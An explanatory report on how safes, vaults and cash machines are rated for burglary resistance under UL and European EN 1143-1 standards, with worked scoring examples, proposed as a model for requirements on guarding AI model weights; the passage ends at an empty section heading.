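# Time ratings for safes, vaults and doors as a model for AI developers' security requirements

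## What does a time rating on a safe or door certify?

A time rating certifies that a safe, vault or door withstood attack with specified tools for a specified number of minutes. Laboratories award these ratings after trying to break into samples, and insurers consult them when deciding which safes to accept for a given value of goods. In the United States, ratings for commercial safes usually come from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a testing organisation founded in 1894. One of its most common labels is TL-30, where TL stands for tool-resistant and 30 is the number of minutes.

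American Security's *What Level of Protection Is Right for You?*, a safe manufacturer's guide to the labels, describes the test. The testers may use power saws, cutting wheels, carbide drills, grinding points and other portable electric tools, as well as ordinary hand tools, lock picks and devices that apply pressure. The tools allowed for a class are its *tool set*. A model earns its label if, in 30 minutes of *net working time*, the testers neither open the door nor cut a hole of six square inches (two inches by three, for instance) through the door or front face. Net working time counts only the minutes they spend attacking the safe. The clock stops whenever the tool comes off the metal, as Safe and Vault Store's *Burglary Ratings*, a retailer's guide, explains. Time spent changing a drill bit therefore doesn't count, and a 30-minute test can take well over half an hour.

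The label therefore records only that one team failed to open the safe within the rated time. The safe would carry the same label whether the team would have needed one more minute or another two hours.

A time rating also depends on what counts as getting in, since a thief can take rings through a much smaller hole than a person can fit through. For gun safes, UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* describes two levels of test that both last ten minutes. At the higher level, the testers have the most advanced tools and need to make a hole of only two square inches instead of six. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a 1993 handbook on protecting military buildings, counts a wall as penetrated when an intruder can get past it, and puts the smallest opening a person can pass through at 96 square inches.

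### What the label leaves out

A time rating does not always cover the back and sides of a safe. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (UL 687, 2005) lists TL-30 among the classes in which testers attack only "the door and front face". The suffix X6, as in TL-30X6, means that the body has also passed the attack. The body of a plain TL-30 safe has to meet a construction rule instead, which according to American Security requires walls equivalent to at least one inch of steel of a specified strength, with welds of matching strength. A plain TL-30 rating therefore doesn't show how long the back and sides would resist a burglar. Testing only the front makes some sense where the building blocks access to the other sides. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) notes that makers of in-wall and in-floor safes often protect only the door, on the assumption that the surroundings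 block every other approach.

TL-30 also excludes cutting torches and explosives, for which UL 687 has the separate classes TRTL and TXTL, so a TL-30 label doesn't indicate how well a safe resists a torch. The rating also doesn't cover a thief who takes the whole safe away and opens it without time pressure. Again there is a construction rule instead of a test. The safe must weigh at least 750 pounds or come with anchoring instructions, which the owner may not follow. UL (2015) describes separate tests for fire resistance.

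The largest omission concerns the lock. Someone who has the combination needs no tools and almost no time, so the Department of Defense handbook lists "insider compromise" as a separate tactic from forced entry. An outsider may also be able to open the lock by *manipulation*, which means working out the combination from small differences in how the dial behaves. This has little to do with the strength of the door, and UL grades locks on a separate scale. A TL-30 safe must have a lock from one of the better groups. Blaze reports that mechanical locks in the lowest of these, Group 2M, are supposed to resist manipulation by an expert for up to two hours, and those in Group 1 for at least twenty hours. The same safe can thus be rated for 30 minutes against a saw and two hours against manipulation, and neither figure can be worked out from the other.

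Electronic locks fit this scheme less well. Blaze doubted in 2004 that anyone knew how to measure their security. *Hacking Electronic Safes* (Schneier, 2025) reports that two researchers, Omo and Rowley, found two ways to open safes fitted with Securam Prologic locks. One exploits a feature that the manufacturer intended for locksmiths, and Omo said that he could produce the code for such a safe on the spot with "no specialized hardware, nothing". A thief who can open a safe this way has no reason to attempt the kind of attack that its time rating measures.

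Finally, a time rating certifies a design rather than an individual safe. Testing destroys the sample, so laboratories use a *type test*, in which they attack samples and apply the result to every product built to the same design. The rating is less reliable if the product differs from the samples or if the test is old. *How Safe Is Your Safe?*, an article in the jewellery trade magazine JCK, describes a programme in which UL reviews listed products every seven years, partly to check that the products sold still match the one that passed and partly because, according to UL engineer Steve Schmit, burglars' tools keep improving. UL can also act between reviews. In July 2000 it warned that two safes with an Israeli manufacturer's name plates and a TRTL-15X6 rating might not give the protection expected of them, and it suspended the manufacturer's use of the label on those safes.

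### From the safe to the attacker's effort

In this report, a *barrier* is anything an attacker must get through, such as a safe, a vault, a door, a wall, or a technical control on a computer. A barrier's *delay* is the time it adds between the start of an attack and its success. Delay includes the time a burglar spends changing a blade or resting an arm, whereas net working time is measured in a laboratory and excludes such pauses.

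The Department of Defense handbook adds up delay over a whole site, including the time an intruder spends walking between barriers. In its example, a thief takes about eight minutes to climb a fence, force a door and a lock, open a container and escape. Opening the container takes three of those minutes. The department's *Design to Resist Forced Entry* (2020) superseded the handbook but adds up delay the same way. The delay an owner needs depends on how soon someone notices the attack and how soon help arrives.

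Time is only part of the effort an attack takes. A broader term is *work factor*, which covers the time, people, skill, equipment or money an attacker needs to succeed. Computer scientists will know it from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. In Wikipedia's summary of the paper, it means comparing what it takes to get around a mechanism with a potential attacker's resources. A TL-30 rating covers only the time, with the equipment fixed and the skill of UL's testers taken as given.

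Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The theft leaves the original in place, and police cannot undo it by recovering a copy, since the thief may have made many others. A government that wants developers to guard their weights can write a list of controls, such as encrypting the files, restricting who may open them, keeping logs and locking the server room. A developer could comply with every item without anyone knowing whether a theft would take one competent person an afternoon or an intelligence service two years. A safe rating instead describes an attacker and an amount of effort that has been tested. Blaze wrote that his own field, information security, had nothing approaching the metrics of physical security, and that a cheap, low-risk attack could bring a valuable and easily copied reward. That judgement is more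 than twenty years old, but developers with valuable weights still face the type of loss he described.

### Five ways to classify burglary resistance

Time under attack is only one possible basis for a grade. ESSA's *Classification concepts in Burglary Standardization* (2020) drew on more than 50 burglary standards from around the world and identified five: design, time, tools, risk and machine test. ESSA, the European Security Systems Association, is an industry body, and the paper's author, Falko Adomat, was its deputy manager and worked in standards groups. He describes the five concepts clearly and specifically, but his preference for the one behind Europe's own standard for safes calls for a little more caution.

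Under the design concept, the standard prescribes how to build the product, down to the thickness of walls and bolts, and the manufacturer follows it. No one tests the product by attacking it. The German cabinet standard VDMA 24992 worked like this. Any competent workshop could build to it, development was quick, and customers knew exactly what they were buying. The concept's chief weakness was that burglars knew this too. In ESSA's view, a standard can describe a wall precisely, but any description of a door leaves out something important. The German standard was revised repeatedly to remove flaws before it was withdrawn.

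Machine tests are also designed mainly for repeatability, so that two laboratories should get the same result. The European standard for security glazing, EN 356, uses a mechanical axe, and glass must withstand 30 blows for class P6B and 50 for P7B. Unlike a burglar, however, a machine does not adjust to how the material responds to the tool. ESSA gives the example of EN 1303, a standard for lock cylinders that includes an automated drilling test. A cylinder can pass this test and still be defeated by a skilled person with a drill.

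The other three concepts put human attackers back into the test but differ in what they count. The time concept counts minutes. Its purest example is ULSE's *Burglary Resistant Vault Doors and Modular Panels* (2004), or UL 608, which has four classes running from 15 minutes to two hours of net working time, all tested with the same tools. Anyone can understand such a rating and compare it with the time guards or police need to arrive. But a minute with a screwdriver counts the same as a minute with a heavy tool that may set off the alarm, and the rating doesn't reflect how many cutting discs a burglar would have to bring. A customer worried only about crowbars must also pay for resistance to every other tool on the list.

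Two ratings of the same length can also represent different levels of security if the tests used different tools. UL 291, the American standard for cash machines, has two levels, both rated at 15 minutes. ESSA estimates that the second, which has a different tool list, gives at least four times the security of the first. The paper does not show how ESSA arrived at that figure, but the general point hardly depends on it.

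Under the tool concept, the classes differ mainly in the tools the attacker carries. The European door and window standard EN 1630, which laboratories use together with EN 1627, has six classes, and its cutting tools range from a knife with a 120 mm blade in the lowest to a 230 mm disc grinder in the highest. A buyer who worries about one sort of tool can pick the class that includes it. The concept doesn't account for how much of the tool set the attacker needed. Testers at the third class have about 30 tools to choose from. In ESSA's example, a door that comes off with an Allen key gets the same result as one that can be defeated only with a hammer, several wedges, a crowbar, a hacksaw and a drill used together. A manufacturer also can't work out how to reach the next class by calculation, such as by doubling a thickness, because each class is in effect a new test.

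The risk concept is meant to correct both faults by assigning values to the tools. EN 1143-1, the European standard for safes and vaults, gives each tool one value for the effort of bringing and using it and another for the risk it carries. The laboratory combines these values with the attack time into a score in resistance units. ESSA considers this the closest of the five to a real burglary and the least likely to leave weak points in a product. It also concedes the main objection, that the values are subjective. Committee members have to agree on values for tools such as drills and torches, which leads to compromises. Revisions take longer than for other standards, and the values become outdated as tools and habits change. A buyer also needs someone to explain a score in resistance units, but not a rating of "30 minutes".

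No concept is best in every respect, as ESSA says. Construction rules are the easiest to reproduce but omit the most attack methods. The risk score covers the most but requires the most judgement. Many standards mix the concepts. ESSA lists UL 687, for example, under design, time and tools. This fits the TL-30 label, which combines a required one-inch wall, a 30-minute test and a fixed list of saws and drills.

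### From construction rules to attack tests

Until the 1970s the standards of Germany, Austria, Switzerland and Belgium relied mainly on construction rules. ESSA argues that if every manufacturer builds to the same published pattern, a burglar who has learned to open one safe can open all of its kind in much the same way. It also argues that a firm gains nothing by inventing a better wall when the standard dictates how the wall is built. In the German RAL-RG 622 series of vault standards, ESSA classes the 1970 edition under design and RAL-RG 622/1, from 1987, under risk. Countries that have written entirely new standards over the past 40 years have usually chosen the risk concept, and ESSA knows of no current standard that rests on construction rules alone.

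Elsewhere the change was less complete. Standards combined design, time and tools in the United States from the 1930s, in India from the 1950s and in South Africa from the 1960s. The United States also had a second system alongside UL's. NCJRS's *Guide to Physical Security* (1980) explained how safes were classified under the standards of both UL and the Insurance Services Office. American Security still describes two grades from the insurance industry that don't measure how long a door would resist attack. A "B" safe has a steel door less than an inch thick, and a "C" safe has one an inch thick or more.

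An attack test lets manufacturers choose their materials, and they have used some that a rule specifying inches of steel would have excluded. Schmit told JCK about barriers that combined concrete with cast metal and ceramic rods, so that a burglar who chipped through the concrete would hit something much harder. One company was selling a lighter copper-based material that it said resisted torches better.

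The old weakness partly remains, because a type test still applies one result to thousands of identical products. Blaze gives the example of relockers, devices inside a safe that jam the bolts when an attack triggers them. In a mass-produced safe, a burglar can predict where the relockers are and work around them. Makers of some expensive safes therefore place them at random in each unit, so a burglar cannot use what he learned from one safe on the next and has to use slower methods, such as drilling through more of the hardened plate.

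## How does UL test a safe for 15 or 30 minutes?

UL's testers know a safe's construction before they attack it, as a burglar would who had studied a mass-produced model. According to Safe and Vault Store, they have the manufacturer's blueprints and can take the safe apart beforehand. UL's *Testing Looks for Easy Way to Rob an ATM* (2019) describes a test of a cash machine's security container at UL's laboratory in Northbrook, Illinois. Two staff members began by studying the lock, hinges and door from the inside. Cyndi Prosser, an engineering associate at UL, said they did this because some real break-ins are inside jobs. They then attacked the container with electric drills and an eight-pound sledgehammer. They broke several drill bits but opened the door in under 11 minutes by knocking some screws out of place, which dislodged the lock. The container had to go back to its manufacturer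 for redesign.

UL tests safes under a standard called UL 687. The current, fifteenth edition is Underwriters Laboratories' *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), and a revision in February 2020 only updated the title page. One reseller charges €631 for the full text, so most buyers probably know the test from retailers' web pages, which contradict each other on basic points. UL's own wording is a better guide. ULSE, which publishes UL's standards, lists the classes of UL 687 and the faces that testers attack in each. UL 1037, the standard for gun safes and other residential containers, describes a very similar test. Intertek, another testing company, reprints the attack clauses of UL 1037 in its *Standards Update Notice* (2019). The Level II test in UL 1037 uses the tools and hole size that retailers give for TL-15, but lasts ten minutes instead of 15.

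### From the sample to the hole

Testers start with a sample in its normal position. At the lowest level of UL 1037, they install the container as its owner would, fixed to the building if the design calls for that. They may then make separate attacks on the door, the body, the lock and boltwork, or any other part that might give way. ESSA says laboratories generally get several tries at a product. Testers can therefore drop a method that works badly and try a better one, whereas a burglar can practice this way only by obtaining the same model.

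At the two higher levels of UL 1037, two experienced operators work under a test director. *UL Rated Safes*, a page by the retailer American Security Safes, also reports two testers for every TL class, but it gives the time limit for TL-15 as 5 minutes, not the 15 in the name.

Another page from the same retailer, American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, gives size limits for the TL-15 tools: hammers of up to eight pounds, pry bars of up to five feet and drills of up to half an inch. According to Safe and Vault Store, testers use abrasive cutting wheels and power saws only in the TL-30 test. A TL-30 safe has therefore resisted a stronger set of tools for twice as long, so its advantage over a TL-15 safe is more than the extra 15 minutes.

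Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* says the six-square-inch hole that counts as entry has to go all the way through. A round hole that size is about 2¾ inches across, and most people would struggle to get a hand through it. Two retailers get the size wrong. Guardian Safe and Vault writes of a "6-inch hole" and Safe and Vault Store of a six-inch square, which would be 36 square inches. A safe that kept testers from making a 36-square-inch hole could still fail the real test, in which they need to open only a sixth of that area.

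Besides surviving the attack, the safe has to meet construction rules on its body, weight and lock. The weight rule requires it to weigh at least 750 pounds or come with anchoring instructions. UL 1037 is slightly stricter because, at its two higher levels, a container under 750 pounds must come with the anchoring hardware too. UL's experience with cash machines shows why such rules exist. Thieves were tearing whole machines off their bases with forklifts and pickup trucks, and UL worked with the banks on anchoring requirements to make this harder. A forklift could also carry away a 750-pound safe that isn't bolted down.

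Sellers disagree about which lock the ratings require. Security Safe Store accepts an ordinary Group 2 combination lock on a TL-15 safe. Blaze describes Group 2 locks as secure against non-experts, with only moderate resistance to manipulation. The usual list for TL-30 starts one step higher, at Group 2M, although Safe and Vault Store says the two classes have the same construction rules except for the door. Security Safe Store may be using an older list, since Blaze called Group 2M a recent addition in 2004. A buyer can check the label on the lock itself instead of relying on these lists.

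### Which minutes count

Net working time leaves out pauses such as changing a drill bit. According to the manufacturer Vault Structures, vault tests also leave out breaks for reviewing the plans. The invented log below follows these rules and covers one attempt on a safe whose manufacturer wants a TL-30 label.

| Wall clock (minutes) | What the testers do | Minutes counted | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
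| 0–6 | Drill into the door near the lock | 6 | 6 |
| 6–9 | Replace a broken bit | 0 | 6 |
| 9–14 | Drill again | 5 | 11 |
| 14–20 | Look into the hole, check the drawings, choose a new spot | 0 | 11 |
| 20–27 | Cut with an abrasive wheel | 7 | 18 |
| 27–32 | Fit a new wheel | 0 | 18 |
| 32–37 | Cut again | 5 | 23 |
| 37–45 | Rest, then fetch the hammer and pry bar | 0 | 23 |
| 45–50 | Hammer and pry until the door opens | 5 | 28 |

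The testers get in after 50 minutes, but they spent 22 of those on pauses. The net working time is 28 minutes, so the safe misses TL-30 by two minutes. The manufacturer could still try for TL-15, which has a shorter time limit and a weaker tool set.

The ratio of total time to working time varies. Hard material that ruins a drill bit every minute causes many more pauses than material that a saw cuts steadily, and the pauses don't count toward the rating. Two safes with the same label may therefore keep a burglar busy for quite different lengths of time.

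The clock runs at the same speed whether one tester is working or two. KL Security's *UL 687 Burglary Safe* suggests otherwise, calling TL-15 a "15-man-minute test". A man-minute is one person working for one minute, so on that reading two testers working together would use up the test in seven and a half minutes. But UL 1037 sets a net working time of ten minutes for a party of two, and UL Solutions' *Residential Security Container Standard Revised* (2017) likewise describes a ten-minute window for two technicians. If both people in the invented log worked whenever the clock ran, they put in 56 man-minutes, twice the net working time.

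Blaze regards the ratings as guidelines, useful mainly for comparing one safe with another, and warns against treating them as a minimum or a maximum for the time a burglar would need. Better tools, or a technique unknown at the time of the test, could open a safe in well under its rated time. But a burglar is unlikely to have conditions as favorable as the laboratory's, so a real burglary could also take longer.

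### The classes from TL-15 to TXTL-60X6

ULSE lists nine classes with a time in their names, and a deposit safe without one.

| Class | Minutes | Tools | Faces attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | 15 | Hand and power tools | Door and front face |
| TL-30 | 30 | Hand and power tools, including cutting wheels and saws | Door and front face |
| TRTL-30 | 30 | Hand and power tools, torch | Door and front face |
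| TL-15X6 | 15 | Hand and power tools | Door and whole body |
| TL-30X6 | 30 | Hand and power tools | Door and whole body |
| TRTL-15X6 | 15 | Hand and power tools, torch | Door and whole body |
| TRTL-30X6 | 30 | Hand and power tools, torch | Door and whole body |
| TRTL-60X6 | 60 | Hand and power tools, torch | Door and whole body |
| TXTL-60X6 | 60 | Hand and power tools, torch, explosives | Door and whole body |

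The "X6" stands for six sides. Liberty Safe's *Home & Gun Safe Ratings*, a manufacturer's guide, lists them for TL-30X6 as the door or face, back, bottom, top and sides. Without the suffix, the body only has to meet the construction rule. UL 687 also allows the maker of a TL-15 or TL-30 safe with a solid metal body to mark a place where an installer may later cut an opening for a deposit chute. No class with a 60-minute rating or an explosives test limits the attack to the front.

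The number of sides tested can matter more than the number of minutes. *UFC 4-026-01* (2020), the Department of Defense's criteria for forced entry, tells designers to assume that intruders will find the weakest element of a barrier. A layer of defence therefore gets only the delay of its weakest wall, floor, roof or door. Under that rule, a TL-30 safe in the middle of a room can't count as 30 minutes, because nobody has tested its back. A TL-15X6 safe in the same place has resisted for 15 minutes on every side, so it may be the better choice despite the lower number.

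### Gun safes and vaults

Until 2016, UL had a single rating for residential security containers, which shops usually sell as gun safes. According to UL Solutions, manufacturers wanted to show that some were stronger than others, so UL kept the old five-minute test as Level I and added two more levels.

At Level I, one operator who knows the container's construction attacks it for five minutes. Hammers may weigh no more than three pounds, hand tools may be no longer than 18 inches, and the only power tool allowed is an electric drill with bits of up to a quarter of an inch. The container fails if the operator opens the door or makes a hole four inches across (about 12½ square inches) in any surface. For portable containers, testers also drop three samples twice each from about a metre onto concrete, and the door must stay shut. UL Solutions says that the drop test applies to products of 750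 pounds or less, and that a manufacturer can avoid it by providing a reliable way to mount the container.

Levels II and III are the ten-minute tests described earlier, each with two operators and heavier tools. At Level II the hole must be in the door or front face, so the test covers fewer sides than the five-minute one. At Level III the operators also have cutting wheels and power saws. The hole need only be two square inches, and it can be in the body as well. The lock requirement also rises, from Group 2M to Group 1 for mechanical locks.

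A Level III gun safe is hard to rank against a TL-15 safe. The TL-15 test is five minutes longer, but the Level III testers have stronger cutting tools, more sides to choose from and a much smaller hole to make. A thief with a disc cutter and access to the back might find the TL-15 safe easier to open, despite its longer time rating.

The seventh and current edition of UL 608, the vault standard, dates from 2004, and ULSE reaffirmed it in 2022. The standard covers vault doors and the prefabricated panels that form a vault's floor, walls and ceiling. ULSE lists Class M as 15 minutes, Class 1 as half an hour, Class 2 as one hour and Class 3 as two hours. In every class, testers may combine mechanical tools, electric tools and cutting torches. They may not use explosives or a burning bar, which is a steel tube that burns in a stream of oxygen.

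Vault Structures describes the UL 608 vault test, in which a team of three tries to make an opening of 96 square inches, large enough for a person, through a panel, between two panels or at floor level. That opening is 16 times the size of the one that fails a TL-30 safe under UL 687. The vault team also has one more member than the safe team, and a torch. A Class 1 vault's 30-minute rating is therefore not equivalent to a TL-30 safe's.

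The owner of a vault also has to match the ratings of its parts. Under the Defense Department's rule, a vault's rating is that of its weakest element, so a Class 3 door in a wall of Class M panels gives a 15-minute vault, because a burglar can go through the wall.

### Two cash machines with 15-minute ratings

Underwriters Laboratories' *Automated Teller Systems* (2012, reaffirmed in 2021) is the current edition of UL 291, the standard for cash machines. It calls its break-in tests "Resistance to expert attack". A machine for use only during business hours has to resist for five minutes, which UL accepts because the owner empties it every night. Machines that hold cash around the clock have to resist for 15 minutes, at either Level 1 or Level 2.

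ESSA bases the estimate mentioned earlier, that Level 2 is at least four times as secure, on the different tool list. Adding a single powerful tool can have an effect this large, even where a dozen weaker ones might make no difference, because testers mostly use whichever tool works fastest, as ESSA notes.

The tool list is probably only part of the explanation. According to UL, Level 1 testers use hand tools against the container's door, whereas Level 2 testers have more aggressive tools and may attack any part of the container. A container with a strong door and a weaker back could in principle last 15 minutes at Level 1 and fail early at Level 2, even if the testers used the same tools at both levels.

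## How does EN 1143-1 combine tools and minutes into one score?

A rating in minutes can hide large differences between tools, as with the two cash machines. The European standard EN 1143-1 avoids this by combining tools and minutes into one score, measured in *resistance units* (RU). A safe scores high if an attack on it is slow, noisy or dependent on equipment that is hard to get and carry.

EVS's *Secure storage units* (2019), the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, lists the current edition as valid from 2 May 2019. Malaysia adopted the previous edition (2012), and Department of Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reprints it, including the formula and the list of tools. SIST (2019), the Slovenian version of the current edition, does not list the formula among its changes. The main tool list gained only a power supply, a plug and a cable connector. A new edition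 is being drafted, and DIN's *Secure storage units* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the draft, gives 29 October 2026 as the end of public comment. BSI's *NWIP for the Revision of EN 1143-1:2019 Secure storage units*, a notice from the British standards body, gives reasons for the revision including hydraulic tools, demand for smaller safes, and network-connected locks.

### The formula

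The score for one attack, in resistance units, is

V = (t × c) + B

Here t is the total number of minutes the testers' tools were in use, c is the highest *coefficient* among the tools they used, and B is the sum of those tools' *basic values*. The laboratory rounds the result up to the next whole number.

The coefficient is a number of RU per minute. It reflects noise, smoke, fumes and anything else that makes someone more likely to notice the burglary. The basic value is a fixed number of RU that the testers add once for each tool, however briefly they use it. It reflects the difficulty of obtaining the tool, carrying it to the site and operating it there, and the knowledge this takes.

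A safe earns more points per minute against a more powerful tool because the score measures the effort and risk of the attack for the burglar. A minute of loud hammering is riskier for him than a minute with a screwdriver. However, an attack with a more powerful tool takes fewer minutes, which lowers the score.

The standard sorts tools into five categories, each with one coefficient.

| Category | Coefficient (RU per minute) | Examples from the 2012 edition |
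|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Small screwdrivers and wrenches, hammers with heads of up to 1.5 kg, electric drills of up to 500 W |
| B | 7.5 | Crowbars of up to 1.5 m, hammers with heads of up to 3 kg, small electric hammers |
| C | 10 | Building hammers of up to 1,350 W, medium cutting torches |
| D | 15 | Large cutting torches, core drills mounted on a rig |
| S | 35 | Wall saws and core drills of up to 11,000 W |

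Testers may use category S only against strongrooms, the standard's term for vaults, and their doors. Basic values vary even more than coefficients. A small screwdriver has a basic value of 0, a long crowbar 7, a building hammer 25 and a wall saw 245. Consumable parts have their own values, from 1 for an ordinary steel drill bit to 140 for the longest diamond core bit. A safe that wears out six drill bits therefore scores higher than one that wears out two in the same time.

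EN 1143-1 defines one resistance unit as the resistance from one minute's use of a tool with a coefficient of 1 and a basic value of 0. Every tool on the list has a higher coefficient. Using a small screwdriver for 12 seconds, for example, adds one unit.

The formula applies the highest coefficient of any tool used to every minute of the attack, rather than multiplying each tool's minutes by that tool's own coefficient. If testers drill for an hour at 5 RU a minute and then use a building hammer for one minute, all 61 minutes count at 10 RU a minute. The clause with the formula contains no reason for this. One possible reason is that a minute of loud noise can expose the whole burglary, though that hardly applies to quiet work the burglar did beforehand.

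### Which seconds count

EN 1143-1 calls t the *operating time*. Like UL's net working time, it leaves out pauses, including those for inspections, clearing debris and moving a drill stand. The testers may set up their tools beforehand, with a bit already in the drill, because the basic values cover that work.

The clock keeps running during some interruptions, such as when the testers remove a jammed drill bit that they need to get out to continue, topple a safe to reach another side, or briefly lift an electric hammer to change its angle.

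For hammers swung with both hands, the laboratory counts blows instead of timing the work, presumably because testers differ in strength and get tired. Each blow of a category A hammer directly on the safe counts as one second, and each blow of a category B hammer on a chisel counts as four. The limit is 250 blows in one attack, which comes to almost 17 minutes with the category B hammer and chisel.

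At most two people may work on the safe at once. They may not use two electric tools, two thermal tools, or one of each at the same time, so they can't halve the time by doing so.

### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory attacks a small safe whose manufacturer hopes for grade I. To pass, the safe must score at least 50 RU against attempts to open the door. The times below are invented, but the coefficients and basic values come from the 2012 edition.

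In the first attack, the testers use a 500 W drill, which has a coefficient of 5 and a basic value of 7, and wear out three steel bits with a basic value of 1 each. The door opens after six minutes of drilling around the lock. In the second attack, on an undamaged sample, they use a building hammer, with a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 25, and a chisel with a basic value of 4. They get in after two minutes. In the third attack, they drill for five minutes, then finish by using the building hammer for one minute.

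| Attack | Operating time | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill, three bits | 6 minutes | 6 × 5 + 7 + 3 | 40 RU |
| Building hammer, one chisel | 2 minutes | 2 × 10 + 25 + 4 | 49 RU |
| Drill with three bits, then hammer with chisel | 6 minutes | 6 × 10 + 7 + 3 + 25 + 4 | 99 RU |

The safe's rating is its lowest score, 40 RU, which is too low for grade I. If the rating were in minutes, it would depend on the building hammer, which opened the safe in a third of the time the drill took. Under EN 1143-1 the drill is the more serious threat, because a burglar can carry it in a bag and use it without much noise. The hammer would have to open the safe in 66 seconds to match the drill's score.

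The third attack took as long as the first but scored more than twice as much. If each tool's minutes had counted at that tool's own coefficient, its score would have been 74 instead of 99. Testers who want the lowest score therefore have a reason to avoid switching to a louder tool for the last minute, but a burglar doesn't and may well use the combination that gets him in fastest.

The tool that sets the result can also change as safes get stronger. If a better door makes both single-tool attacks take ten times as long, 60 minutes of drilling score at least 310 RU and 20 minutes with the building hammer score 229, so the hammer now sets the result. The hammer's basic value made up more than half of its score on the weak safe, but makes up only a small part on the strong one. Basic values matter most at the bottom of the scale, where a burglar needs a tool for only a few minutes.

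### Two openings and eleven grades

For safes, the standard sets separate minimums for two sizes of opening. *Partial access* means that at least one of three rigid test blocks can pass through the hole: a cylinder 125 mm across, a square block with 112 mm sides, or a rectangular block of 100 by 125 mm. Each has a cross-section of about 19 square inches, roughly three times the area of the hole that fails a TL-30 safe. A burglar could put an arm through and take out small items.

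*Complete access* means a hole about eight times as large, for instance 300 by 330 mm. Removing the door also counts, as does opening it at least 300 mm wide over at least 80% of the inside height. If the safe is built into a wall or floor, pulling it out is enough.

| Grade | Partial access (RU) | Complete access (RU) | Locks required | Partial access after an explosion, for EX (RU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
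| 0 | 30 | 30 | One, class A | – |
| I | 30 | 50 | One, class A | – |
| II | 50 | 80 | One, class A | 4 |
| III | 80 | 120 | One, class B | 6 |
| IV | 120 | 180 | Two, class B | 9 |
| V | 180 | 270 | Two, class B | 14 |
| VI | 270 | 400 | Two, class C | 20 |
| VII | 400 | 600 | Two, class C | 30 |
| VIII | 550 | 825 | Two, class C | 41 |
| IX | 700 | 1,050 | Two, class C | 53 |
| X | 900 | 1,350 | Two, class C | 68 |

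A safe has to reach both minimums for a grade. If its lowest scores are 85 RU for partial access and 110 RU for complete access, it is grade II, because the partial-access score is high enough for grade III but the complete-access score is not.

Strongrooms have grades 0 to XIII and a minimum score only for complete access, which rises to 4,500 RU at grade XIII. Cash-machine safes have a separate scale, from L to VIII. They need openings for paying out notes, and the minimum score is lower where testers enlarge an opening that is in use. At grade V, it is 145 RU instead of 180.

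A separate standard, EN 1300, defines the lock classes. As in the American system, the grade is a poor measure of resistance to someone who can work out the combination, because testers may not use picking or other manipulation that leaves the lock undamaged. Safes under 1,000 kg need at least one anchoring hole, and the anchor must withstand a pull of 50 kilonewtons, or 100 for grade IV and above.

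The minimum time to break into a safe of a given grade depends on the tools used. Complete access at grade V would have to take at least 52 minutes with a 500 W drill and three bits, and at least 24 minutes with a building hammer and one chisel. An owner who needs to know whether guards will arrive in time would have to ask for the times behind the score. Insurers mostly avoid the problem by tying the sums they cover directly to the grade.

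### What EX, GAS, CD and T2 add

Some products have letters after the grade, such as the "EX" in "V EX", which show that the manufacturer paid for an optional test in addition to the ordinary one.

The EX rating covers solid explosives and is available for grade II and above. For a safe, the laboratory places a charge in the middle of the storage space, locks the door and detonates it. In the 2012 edition the charge is 70 grams at grades II to IV and rises to 200 grams from grade VIII. The testers then attack what is left with ordinary tools until they have partial access, and their score must reach the minimum in the last column of the table above. That minimum is about 5% of the ordinary requirement for complete access. At grade II it is 4 RU, which equals 48 seconds with a small screwdriver. An EX rating therefore means that the explosion alone doesn't open the safe, but a burglar may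 need very little work afterwards.

GAS is a similar test for cash-machine safes of grades II to VIII, with the same minimums. The laboratory ignites a mixture of acetylene and oxygen inside the safe and then attacks the safe with tools.

CD stands for core drilling, in which a hollow diamond bit cuts out a cylinder of the wall. To carry the letters CD, any safe of grade IV or above must score 1,000 RU for partial access, which means about an hour of drilling with category D equipment. Strongrooms of grade VIII or above need 10,000 RU for complete access, or more than four and a half hours at 35 RU a minute. The gap between this test and the ordinary one is largest for weaker safes. A grade IV safe needs only 120 RU for partial access in the ordinary test, less than an eighth of the CD requirement.

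T2, new in 2019, means that the product has reached its grade against a second, more modern list of tools. ESSA's examples, quoted by the safe maker Chubbsafes, are disc cutters with thinner discs, new thermic lances (another name for burning bars) and powerful building hammers. The minimums are the same as in the ordinary test. But SIST notes that T2 coefficients reflect a tool's efficiency as well as its noise and smoke. If a more efficient tool gets a higher coefficient, that offsets part of the time it saves. A score of 270 RU therefore doesn't measure quite the same thing under T2 as it does in the ordinary test.

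### How testers look for the lowest score

Unlike TL-30 testers, who stop at 30 minutes, testers under EN 1143-1 normally continue until they get in, and the laboratory then calculates the attack's score. They may stop early if more work could not affect the grade, for example once the score has passed that of an earlier attack.

The score depends on the testers' skill, since a clumsy attack takes longer and makes the safe look stronger. The European Certification Body in Frankfurt, which certifies safes under the ECB-S mark, instructs its laboratories to aim for the best attack conditions the standard permits, so that the test finds the product's minimum resistance (*Type Test Guide*, 2018).

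The testers have advantages before the first attack. The manufacturer must send complete technical documentation, including drawings that show the position of every bolt and lock and any local areas of special protective material. The samples must arrive at least two weeks before the test. The laboratory picks the sizes likely to be weakest from the whole product range, such as the one with the worst ratio of bolts to height and width. It also tests the most critical of the locks the manufacturer plans to fit.

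The laboratory then has to find the most effective tool that the standard allows, and explain why it rejected others. For a free-standing safe, the guide lists about ten ways to open the door alone. Testers can drive in the bolts or cut them, wedge the door open, knock in the lock, or first make a small hole and attack the door from the inside. Under the standard itself, one attack for each type of access can be enough, but more are needed where part of the product is built differently and may be weaker. The guide lets the test leader repeat any attack as many times as needed if it could have been carried out better.

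Laboratories may also calculate a result from parts of separate attacks. In the guide's example, the testers make two holes with a drill and two with a torch, and work out how long four would have taken with either tool alone. This saves samples and lets the laboratory combine the best version of each step, so the lowest score can come from an attack that nobody carried out in full. The calculation also assumes that the third and fourth holes would take as long as the first two, which is plausible for a uniform steel plate but less so for a wall with hard material in unpredictable places.

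The introduction to EN 1143-1 says that real attacks are likely to take considerably longer than the test, and that results and their repeatability depend on the testing team's skill. A more skilled team will find a lower score for the same safe, so a manufacturer could get a higher grade by going to a weaker laboratory. To limit this, the guide requires laboratories to take part in audits and joint tests.

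### The case against the weights, and for them

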